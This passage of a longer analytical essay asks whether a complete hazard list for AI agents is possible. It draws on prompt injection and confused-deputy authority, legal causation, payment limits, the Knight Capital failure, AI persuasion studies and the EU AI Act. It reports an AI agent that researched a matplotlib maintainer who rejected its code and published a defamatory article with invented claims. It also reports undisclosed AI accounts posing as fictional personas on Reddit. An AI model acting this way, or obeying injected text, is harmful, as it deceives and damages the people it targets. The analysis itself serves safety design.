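There is some experimental evidence that whether an agent causes harm depends more on its surroundings than on which model it uses. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers ran five models through 108 recreations of incidents involving AI agents. Each recreation had a matched control that differed only in the hazard. Differences between recreations explained 75% of the variance in how often harm occurred, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%. All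 five models caused harm in 18 of the recreations, and none did in 51.

These results support part of the second premise. They concern whether an agent does something harmful in a given setting, but not how outsiders respond afterwards. They also suggest that a hazard list written for a model without considering its surroundings would leave out most of what matters.

The same researchers found that naming a hazard can greatly reduce harm. In one set of sessions, the five models caused harm between 85% and 98% of the time. When the researchers added a note describing the hazard and its consequence after each tool output, harm fell for all five models, and at least one caused harm in only one session in 40. A note such as "this address is not the accountant's, and the file lists customers' debts" would probably stop the misdirected email. But to write that note, a person or program has to know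 whose address it is.

### Authority and the confused deputy

The third premise, that responses have no counterpart to energy, is the most open to challenge. Perhaps digital agents do have such a quantity and designers have been looking for it in the wrong place. The best candidate is *authority*, meaning everything other systems will do at the agent's request, such as opening a file, sending a message or making a payment.

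Computer security specialists have long worried about authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

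The compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the user did not. The compiler held that permission for a different purpose and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The damage required no break-in because the compiler used its own valid permissions.

The classical solution is to pass the permission along with the file. In *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and hands the open file to the compiler. The compiler no longer has a general permission that a user could exploit by typing the right file name. Computer scientists use the term *capability* for a permission that is passed along with the thing it applies to. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities and ordinary access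 control are fundamentally different, and gives the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

The office agent is also a deputy, since the false auditor had no access to the spreadsheet and asked the agent to use its own. David C argues that a language model is worse than Hardy's compiler because it is "inherently confusable". A compiler can keep the permission for its statistics separate from the name a user types, but a language model receives its employer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between orders and information. Developers can make attacks harder, for instance by marking which text is data, but David C doubts they will ever rule them out.

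David C advises assuming that an attacker can use every tool the agent has, and working out the worst that could happen. Authority then has roughly the role that energy has in a robot cell, because a designer can look it up beforehand and it sets an upper limit on what can go wrong at the agent's end. David C doesn't make this comparison himself, but his proposal is the closest counterpart among those discussed here. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent that followed this rule while reading the false auditor's email could not have opened the spreadsheet for him.

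Under the same rule, the agent could still send the file to the wrong customer, because no outsider wrote anything in that case. The agent was following its employer's instruction with its employer's permissions, but chose the wrong name.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) defines four hazards in an agent's surroundings, each with a precondition. Injection, for example, requires a record that the agent needs to read and that someone other than the user can edit. A designer can look for such records before anything goes wrong, so the definition is informative and at least partly checkable. But the four hazards describe cues that other people plant where the agent will encounter them, so the list doesn't cover every kind of harm.

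### Why authority falls short of energy

A robot arm can't deliver more energy than it has, which limits the harm it can do. Slowing the arm therefore weakens its worst possible blow.

An agent's authority doesn't limit mediated harm in this way, because the recipient acts on his own authority. The office agent had permission to read a file and send an email, but not to take money from customers' bank accounts. Two customers paid €38,000 from their accounts on their own authority after the false auditor persuaded them.

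A spark in a room full of gas also supplies only a tiny fraction of the energy, and the gas supplies the rest. But engineers look for energy stored near the machine, and they can find a gas cylinder by walking round the building. The designer of the office agent would have to look for every bank account, grudge and half-finished fraud belonging to anyone who might read an email. Energy is a useful guide to the hazards of robots partly because the relevant energy is within a few metres, which is why the first premise includes the words "near the machine".

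Other quantities have similar gaps. The table shows how four candidates perform when the false auditor gets the spreadsheet.

| Quantity | What a program can measure | Why it misses the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which files, accounts and commands the agent may use | The agent needs the same permissions to send the file to the accountant |
| Data | How much leaves the company, and whether it has a confidentiality label | The file is the same, and an auditor might have a right to confidential data |
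| Money | How much the agent pays, and to which account | The agent pays nothing |
| Attention | How many people the agent contacts, and how often | The agent sends one email to one person |

Each quantity is still worth measuring. A limit on spending caps the loss from payments that the agent makes itself. A limit on messages would contain an agent that pesters ten thousand people, and a confidentiality label combined with a list of approved recipients would probably catch the email to the wrong customer. But the four quantities have no common unit, so a designer can't add them up or convert one into another, as an engineer can with the energy of a moving arm and the energy of a raised weight. There is also no reason to think that four are enough. A designer could add rows for reputation and trust, and the table would gradually turn into a list compiled from past incidents.

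Joseph Beale, in papers from 1895 and 1920, and Richard Epstein, in 1973, proposed accounts of legal causation based on force, energy and matter in motion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The idea works well for two fires that join and burn down a house, since each fire contributes some of the heat. It has remained mostly a suggestion because legal theorists never made clear what they meant by "energy" and "force". A letter that persuades someone to make a payment would be a hard case for any such theory, because the letter's physical force has nothing to do with the amount paid.

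There remains the objection that, however a chain begins, it ends in one of a few kinds of loss. People lose money, health, privacy, property and not a great deal else. This is largely correct, and it makes a closed list possible. *Owner-Harm* (2026) goes further and closes the list with a single formula. The owner is whoever deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and is accountable for it. The agent causes owner-harm if two conditions hold:

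- U(s′) < U(s₀), where U is the value the owner places on a state of the world, s₀ is the state before the agent acts and s′ is the state afterwards.
- At least one of the agent's actions is a "proximate or distal cause" of the change.

The word "distal" brings in mediated harm, so the formula covers anything that leaves the owner worse off, however many other people are involved. (The customers who paid the false auditor are not owners, so their loss counts only if it also hurts the company.) But to use the formula to stop an email, a program would first have to predict s′, including everything the recipient would do. A list of losses has the same weakness, because it gives only the final results, and the program has to decide whether to stop an action before those results occur.

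Defining a hazard as a condition inside the system can narrow the gap between an agent's action and the harm that follows. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions that can lead to a loss when it meets particular conditions in the environment. If an agent emails payment details to the wrong person, the hazard might be "customers' payment details are with someone who has no right to them", and the recipient's intentions belong to the environment. The company can act on the hazard without being able to predict those intentions, but it still needs to know who has a right to the details, which no sensor on the email could measure.

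The argument from responses therefore holds only in a weaker form. A short, checkable list looks possible where an agent does damage directly or can reach only a few known recipients. Where strangers can respond as they like, authority and the other quantities cover only some of the routes to harm. This is strong evidence against a complete list like the one for robots, but it does not prove that nobody will find a better quantity.

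### Intervening acts in law

Courts have long dealt with harm that passes through other people's decisions. If one person's carelessness gives another the chance to commit a crime, a judge has to decide whether the careless person must compensate the victim.

Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential answer in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They observe that any event has a huge number of necessary conditions. England's defeat of the Spanish Armada required oxygen, but nobody would call oxygen a cause of the victory. In their account, a condition counts as a cause only if it is a free, informed and voluntary human action or an abnormal coincidence. A later event of either sort breaks the causal chain, and whatever came before it becomes a background condition.

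According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English and American courts hold that a later person's act breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's act and the harm only if that person contributes significantly to the harm, has a motive the defendant didn't supply, and is seriously to blame, usually because he intended the harm. His movements must be voluntary, and he must not be acting under threat, necessity or legal duty. He must also be a responsible person rather than a small child or someone who is insane or very drunk.

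The false auditor meets all of these conditions. On this approach, he caused the fraud, and the company's email was a background condition. The customers who paid him don't break the causal chain between his letters and their loss, because he deceived them and they meant no harm.

Suppose that a customer's own AI agent reads the letter and pays the invoice. An AI agent is hardly a responsible person in Hart and Honoré's sense, so its payment would not break the causal chain either. Lawyers would probably focus on the companies behind the agents. At a Washington panel described in *Panel* (Keith, 2026), the lawyer Aaron Rieke said that the legal focus would be on a company's conduct and that the AI model would not be treated as the responsible party. The panellists added that liability may be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong.

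American law has largely moved away from basing liability on who acted last. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs that courts consult but need not follow, limits a careless person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, explain the rule with a series of railway accidents. In one, a train driver fails to sound the horn, and a motorist carelessly pushes a stopped car into the train's path. Both the train driver and the motorist can be liable, and the jury divides the damages between them. In another, a badly made car stalls on the tracks, and the train driver, who has plenty of time to stop, deliberately hits it. The carmaker is not liable, because the risk that a train driver will deliberately hit a stalled car is not one of the risks that make it careless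 to sell a car that stalls.

Applied to the spreadsheet, the rule gives a different result from Hart and Honoré's. It is careless to send a stranger a list of who owes what precisely because he might use it for fraud, so the fraud falls within the risk. If the recipient's printer overheated while printing the file and burned down his office, the fire would fall outside it. (The *Restatement* rule covers physical harm, so it would apply to the fraud only by analogy.)

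Goldberg and Zipursky think the *Restatement* misdescribes what courts do. They cite an appeals court that dismissed a claim against a fertiliser maker whose product terrorists had turned into a bomb, and a court that refused to hold someone liable for co-signing a reckless driver's car loan. Open Casebook presents the change as smaller, because under the previous edition of the *Restatement* a foreseeable crime already did not cut off liability.

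Courts also differ on whether a third party's crime breaks the chain of causation. In an opinion about a cab company and a rescuer, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounted a lower court's view that even a deliberate crime does not break it if the crime was foreseeable and within the risk the first wrongdoer created. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) confirmed that a third party's criminally reckless conduct can still relieve the first wrongdoer of liability. A related dispute concerns the duty to warn. OpenAI faces suits in California over a mass shooting in Canada, and *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company has told the court it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats.

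European rules make it harder for companies to blame someone else. In a case about cybercriminals who obtained personal data, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the holder of the data does not escape liability just because a third party did the damage. The holder has to prove that it was in no way responsible, for instance by showing that its own failings did not cause the loss. A leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the holder has to show that its security was appropriate.

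The EU's new directive on defective products likewise keeps a manufacturer fully liable to the victim when a third party's act contributed to the damage, though a court may reduce the liability if the victim was partly at fault (Council of the European Union, 2024). The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024).

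### Why liability doesn't settle prevention

If a company tried to prevent only the harms for which a court would hold it liable, its list would be shorter but poor. If a court decides that the false auditor alone caused the fraud, the customers have still lost €38,000, which he is unlikely to repay. Goldberg and Zipursky's argument concerns who may sue whom. They take no position on whether governments should use safety rules to stop people from enabling other people's crimes.

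Courts also have an advantage over designers because they consider harm after it has happened. By the time a judge considers the spreadsheet, the recipient, the fraud and the sum of money are known, so the judge can trace how the harm came about and ask whether each step was foreseeable. A designer has to consider every chain of events that might start from an email that hasn't been sent.

The *Restatement* test also does not help the designer find hazards. To apply it, a court asks which risks made the conduct careless and checks whether the harm that occurred was one of them. This requires a list of risks, whether it already exists or is constructed after the event, so it would be circular for an engineer to use the test to draw up a hazard list.

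The GDPR comes closer to what a designer needs, since it requires precautions before any harm occurs. According to the Court of Justice, a company must first identify the risks of a data breach and their possible consequences for people, and then choose security measures that fit. The regulation names destruction, loss, alteration, and unauthorised disclosure or access as risks to consider, but the words "in particular" before the list make it open-ended. Each item is also something that happens to data, so the company still has to work out what a particular reader might do with, for example, a list of unpaid bills.

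## Payments, messages and persuasion as test cases

The office agent at the castings company pays invoices as well as sending files, and an invoice is much easier to check than a spreadsheet of unpaid bills. A payment has an amount, a date and a payee, and the bank's software reads all of them before any money moves. A message has a length and a recipient, but most of its effect comes from its meaning. Persuasion happens in another person's mind, where no device attached to the agent can measure it. A hazard list that is closed, informative and checkable should therefore be easiest to write for payments and hardest for persuasion.

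### Limits on payments

A company can limit the size of each payment, the total paid over a day or a month, and which accounts may receive money. It can also limit its *exposure*, the total it could lose on open positions and orders.

These limits cap the loss. If the agent may pay out at most C per day and somebody reviews the accounts every T days, it can't lose more than C × T between reviews. With a limit of €5,000 a day and a weekly review, the most it can lose is €35,000, whether it has a bug, is tricked or orders the wrong metal. The company sets the cap in advance, much as an engineer sets a robot's top speed.

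Payment schemes for AI agents build in limits of this kind. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It gives a shop a token instead of the customer's card number. The token works only at that shop, up to a maximum amount and until it expires. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, uses *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, signs a price limit and a time window beforehand. The mandate also describes the purchase in ordinary language, which is harder for a program to check.

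Stock markets have a longer record, because software has traded there for decades without anyone reviewing each order. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. The financial half of the rule requires controls that stop three kinds of order before they reach the market, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains:

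- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit on credit or capital
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged singly or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

The list is short, and a program can check every item on it. The other half of the rule requires controls to ensure that the firm meets all "regulatory requirements". The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines these as all the federal securities laws and rules that apply to market access, plus the rules of the industry's self-regulatory bodies. So the rule combines a few measurable limits with something close to an "other" entry that covers a whole body of law.

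### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, took in customers' orders and split them into smaller orders, which it sent to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router went wrong. The SEC's order, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, traces the failure back nine years:

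1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one.
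4. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market for shares that the customers had already received.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't have. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

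Some of the controls in the rule would have done little to prevent this. Knight already rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best current quote, but this limit didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212, and it wouldn't have stopped any order priced within that range. A limit on the size of a single order would probably have failed too, because the average trade was only about 100 shares.

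A check for duplicates would have caught the error. The router had received 212 orders and was sending out millions, but Knight had no control that compared the two numbers.

An enforced limit on capital would also have worked. Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit on its total position, but the limit didn't stop the trading. The final positions, long and short together, came to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in the first second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so stopping at $2 million would have cost it around $140,000. Even if the stop had taken a full minute to work, the loss would have been about $10 million.

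But Knight hadn't connected the account's limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen, didn't display the limits or sound an alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Before the market opened, 97 emails containing the router's internal error messages had mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

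Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes. Knight fixed that problem, and the SEC criticised it for looking no further. A hazard list compiled from Knight's own accidents would have included the use of test data but not Power Peg. A firm can set a capital limit without anticipating either cause. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case brought under the market access rule.

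### What a spending limit misses

Knight's trades also affected people outside the firm. In 75 of the companies, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and helped move the share price by over 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. An automatic capital limit would also have protected the traders who got worse prices, because the same orders that ruined Knight harmed them. But payments that harm other people don't always harm the payer.

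Suppose a fraudster sends the castings company a €180 invoice every month for a listing in a trade directory that doesn't exist. Each invoice is correctly filled in and well below the spending limit, so the agent pays €2,160 over a year. The limit keeps the loss small, but the amounts don't reveal the fraud. A list of approved payees would stop these payments. It would help less against a fraudster who poses as a real supplier and asks the company to update the bank details.

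The size of a payment can also be a poor guide to the harm it causes. A company's agent might pay a data broker €15 for a former employee's home address and pass it to someone who wants to hurt her. The payment would be smaller than most of the company's routine expenses, but it could put her in danger.

Market manipulation causes a similar problem for limits on trading. In *spoofing*, a trader places large orders to sell, waits for others to lower their prices in response, buys cheaply and then cancels the sell orders. US futures law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel the orders before anyone accepts them. Honest traders also cancel large numbers of orders when prices change, so an order's size and price don't distinguish spoofing from honest trading. The harm is mediated, because it depends on how other traders interpret the orders. The market access rule covers manipulation in the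 half that refers to the rest of securities law.

Payment limits therefore pass all three tests for one kind of harm, the direct loss of the owner's money. They cap the damage from fraud without identifying individual frauds, but they offer little protection to anyone other than the owner.

### An agent attacks a volunteer programmer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change that would have made a small improvement in speed. The proposal responded to a request labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026) in *12th February 2026*. Shambaugh had written up that task to give new programmers practice, and the project required every contribution to involve a human who understood the code. He closed the agent's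 proposal.

Shambaugh describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts. The agent studied his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. The article attributed his decision to insecurity about being replaced and presented invented details as facts. The agent posted a link to the article in the project's discussion thread and later apologised.

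The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent working on their own computer with little oversight. Its operator came forward anonymously some days later. In the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and didn't read the article before it appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh also reconstructed a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity, with the article appearing eight hours in. This suggests the software was running by itself, though the operator could still have given it an instruction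 at the start.

About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its article and hadn't read his account or the full discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and had to withdraw its piece. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew at once that the author was an AI and not an obsessive stranger threatening him, he had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had time to publish his own version. The same 1,100-word article could do far more damage to a job seeker who has never heard of OpenClaw.

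### Which item would have covered the article?

The operator had given the agent a very short list of things to avoid: being obnoxious (put more crudely in the original) and leaking private information. Everything else was "fair game", according to the instruction file, which Shambaugh prints in full. The article arguably broke the first rule, but no program can measure obnoxiousness, and the file also included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The second rule is easier to check, but the agent had used information that was already public.

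A more careful operator might have started from some familiar wrongs.

| List item | Does it cover the article? | Can a program detect it before publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Partly; the article mixed invented details with opinions | Only by checking each claim against the facts |
| Disclosure of private information | Hardly, since the sources were public | Fairly well for addresses or phone numbers |
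| Harassment | Doubtful, since it usually means repeated conduct | It can count posts about the same person |
| Spam | No | Yes, by counting messages |
| Criticism of a named person | Yes | Fairly well |

Defamation is an ancient legal wrong, so the operator could have thought of it without knowing anything about AI. That counts against the idea that digital agents are dangerous mainly because they do things nobody has a name for. Shambaugh didn't know of any earlier case of an agent doing this outside a laboratory, and a list compiled from past incidents would probably have missed it. A list of legal wrongs would have come close to covering it. But a rule against defamation is hard for a program to apply. To find out whether Shambaugh rejected the code out of prejudice, the program would have to read the project's policy, the discussion and the history of the request, and then judge his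 motives.

The last item in the table avoids this difficulty by ignoring whether the criticism is fair. A program could hold back any public post that criticises a named person, and it would have held back this one. It would also hold back a negative product review, a report that a named programmer's change had introduced a security flaw, and a complaint that a supplier's manager had missed three delivery dates. A robot rarely needs to press hard on a person to do its job, so a limit on force interferes little with its work. Agents whose job is writing will often have good reason to criticise someone, so the equivalent limit on messages would interfere much more.

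Adding an entry for the incident itself wouldn't help much either. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) describes an agent that "Allegedly Published Personalized Accusatory Blog Post" about a matplotlib maintainer after he closed its request. That describes one event well, but the next agent may send a complaint to someone's employer, and a designer who had prepared for blog posts would not be ready for it.

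The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that the operator's personal data couldn't leak. These safeguards protected the operator, but they didn't limit what the agent could write about Shambaugh, who had no part in the setup.

### Measuring persuasion

An accusation can be checked against the facts, but persuasion may consist entirely of true statements and be exactly what the user asked for. It might still be possible to limit how strong the persuasion is, because researchers have become fairly good at measuring this.

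Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025). Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and told the models which side to argue. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference, in percentage points, between the participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

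| Comparison | Persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 9.0 |
| Model told only to be as persuasive as it can | 8.3 |
| Model told to concentrate on facts and evidence | 10.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | adds 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | adds 2.3 |
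| Giving the model personal information about the participant | adds 0.4 |

Using personal information to tailor messages to each voter, the focus of much public debate, made little difference here. Facts made a larger difference, and the instruction to use evidence worked better than seven others, including ones based on storytelling and on appeals to the listener's moral values. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

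Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. They rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Claims tended to be less accurate under the more persuasive settings. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% under average conditions.

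When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. This suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making very many claims quickly.

### Could an average shift serve as a limit?

A developer could test a new model on a few thousand volunteers and withhold it if their opinions shifted by more than, say, ten points on average. Robot companies similarly press a robot's arm against a measuring device before letting it work beside people. The test would give a repeatable measurement before the model had done any harm.

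The first problem with such a limit is that it applies to an average. An average shift of ten points might mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that nine people in ten didn't move and the tenth went from 0 to 100. The second case could be much more dangerous. The lawsuit over the woman with epilepsy is about what a conversation did to one person, and a court could learn little about her from an average across thousands of healthy volunteers.

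The result also depends on how the model was tested. The table shows that a short instruction can raise the effect by more than two points, and anyone who uses a model can write such an instruction. A robot arm's effective mass varies with its posture, but an engineer can calculate the worst case, whereas nobody knows how to calculate the most persuasive instruction for a model.

The experimenters could measure the average persuasive effect because they had a control group. Once the model is in use without one, even that average can't be measured. A program monitoring a single conversation between the office agent and a customer can't determine how much of his change of mind the agent caused, because it can't observe what he would have thought without the conversation.

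It may be better to limit speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The models produced 294 words in less than a second, and shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters, partly by letting them practise against the AI, didn't close the gap. But when the researchers made a model write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

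Any program can count words and seconds, so this limit can be checked, a little like the speed limit on a robot arm. But its benefit is modest, because the slowed model still shifted opinions about as far as the coached debaters, who managed 9.7 points. A swindler as skilled as a world-class debater would still be a concern. The limit would also slow down an agent explaining a medicine's side effects, where the patient benefits from getting a lot of information quickly.

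Even the right time to measure the effect is unclear. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. On that evidence, a single conversation about politics matters less than the immediate figures suggest. But a decision can have consequences that last after the persuasion fades. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the effect on a new decision had disappeared, but the first donations had already been made. Similarly, a customer who signs a contract after a persuasive conversation can still be bound by it once the effect of the conversation has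 gone.

The deepest objection is that a large shift may be good. If a man believes that a safe vaccine is deadly and a model changes his mind with accurate evidence, he has learned something. If a model uses invented evidence to persuade him of the opposite, it has manipulated him. Both conversations might move him by 30 points, but they differ in how the model changed his mind. The size of the shift wouldn't show which had happened, because accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Asking him afterwards wouldn't settle it either, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims it had made.

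### AI accounts on a debating forum

An experiment on Reddit shows how hard it can be to see that difference in the text itself. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to any comment that changes their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone. Their summary of the results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers comments under 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after the researchers excluded deleted posts.

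Comments written using personal details that another model had guessed from the poster's history earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments written without those details, 9% for comments in the forum's own style and 3% for human comments. Over the whole experiment, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder, a news site.

The comparison with humans somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the system drafted 16 replies to each post and published the best, while the human figure includes every direct reply, however careless. But the personalised comments also did better than 98% of the forum's most successful human users, so the AI was clearly good at earning deltas. As in the *Science* experiments, personal details made little difference. It is less clear what a delta measures, since it records a public concession in a forum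 where people go to have their minds changed, and nobody checked what they believed a month later.

The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers' planned instructions, which Willison quotes, prohibited the models from lying about "facts and real events" but allowed them to "make up a persona" and describe its past experiences. The exception to this one-item list of prohibitions permitted most of what people later objected to.

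The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher read every comment before it appeared to check that it was harmless. This human review was a better safeguard than an automatic filter. A comment by a rape survivor about her own experience may well be harmless. But the forum's moderators objected that the survivor did not exist and that nobody had agreed to take part, and a reader could not tell either from the comment's text.

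The university at first described the risks as minimal. After Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, it said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the university also promised a stricter ethics review that would involve online communities beforehand.

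### Where the EU draws the line

European law makes the same distinction between informing and manipulating. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models names harmful manipulation as a risk, and Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in application since February 2025, bans certain forms of it. The ban on manipulation has four elements, all of which must be present:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
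2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require deception. The Act's preamble says that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

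If the office agent talks the hesitant customer into a larger contract by showing him accurate delivery times and prices, it has persuaded him lawfully, even if he regrets the contract later. If it invents a rival buyer who is about to take the last production slot, it has used a deceptive technique. A regulator would then have to ask whether the customer would have signed anyway and how badly the contract hurt him. The harm would probably be significant if he lost his business, but not if he overpaid by a few hundred euros.

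Under the Act, whether influence is banned depends on its means and its consequences, not on how many points the customer's opinion moved. This avoids the main objection to a limit based on average effects, but it also makes the ban hard to turn into a safety device. A program can test part of the first element, for instance by checking the agent's claims about production slots against the company's own schedule. The other three elements depend on what the customer understood, what he would have done otherwise and what happens to him afterwards.

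The ban also doesn't cover every harm from persuasion. It leaves out deception with minor consequences and honest arguments that lead a healthy, solvent adult into a disastrous decision. Most people would probably not want such arguments banned.

Article 50 of the Act contains a simpler rule, which requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A program can easily check for such a notice, and one on each of the Zurich accounts would have exposed the false personas immediately. It might not have made the arguments less convincing, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

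## Lists of what an agent can harm

The EU's ban on manipulation applies only where someone suffers significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A designer could likewise start with the harm and list what people can lose, such as data, money, health or reputation, without trying to foresee how an agent might cause the loss. Security specialists, lawmakers and AI researchers have all written such lists, some with only three or four items.

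Three actions by the castings company's office agent help to compare these lists:

- **The deletion.** A script that the agent wrote to tidy the database deletes a year of orders.
- **The spreadsheet.** The agent emails the list of unpaid bills to the false auditor.
- **The credit report.** The company lets the agent report late payers to a credit agency. The agent correctly reports that the owner of a small machine shop is 90 days behind. His bank cancels his overdraft, and the shop closes a week before a large payment was due to reach him.

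The credit report is accurate and lawful, and the company authorised it, but it costs a man his business.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The nearest thing to a short closed list comes from computer security. Specialists describe their work as protecting three properties of information, often called the security triad. *Confidentiality* means that only people with a right to the information can see it. *Integrity* means that nobody changes or destroys it improperly. *Availability* means that the people who need it can access it in time.

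The triad covers two cases well: the deletion, which leaves the sales staff without their orders, and the emailed spreadsheet, which reaches someone who has no right to it. Confidentiality is lost as soon as the email arrives, whatever the fake auditor does next. The GDPR's examples of what can happen to personal data, from destruction to unauthorised disclosure, largely overlap with the triad.

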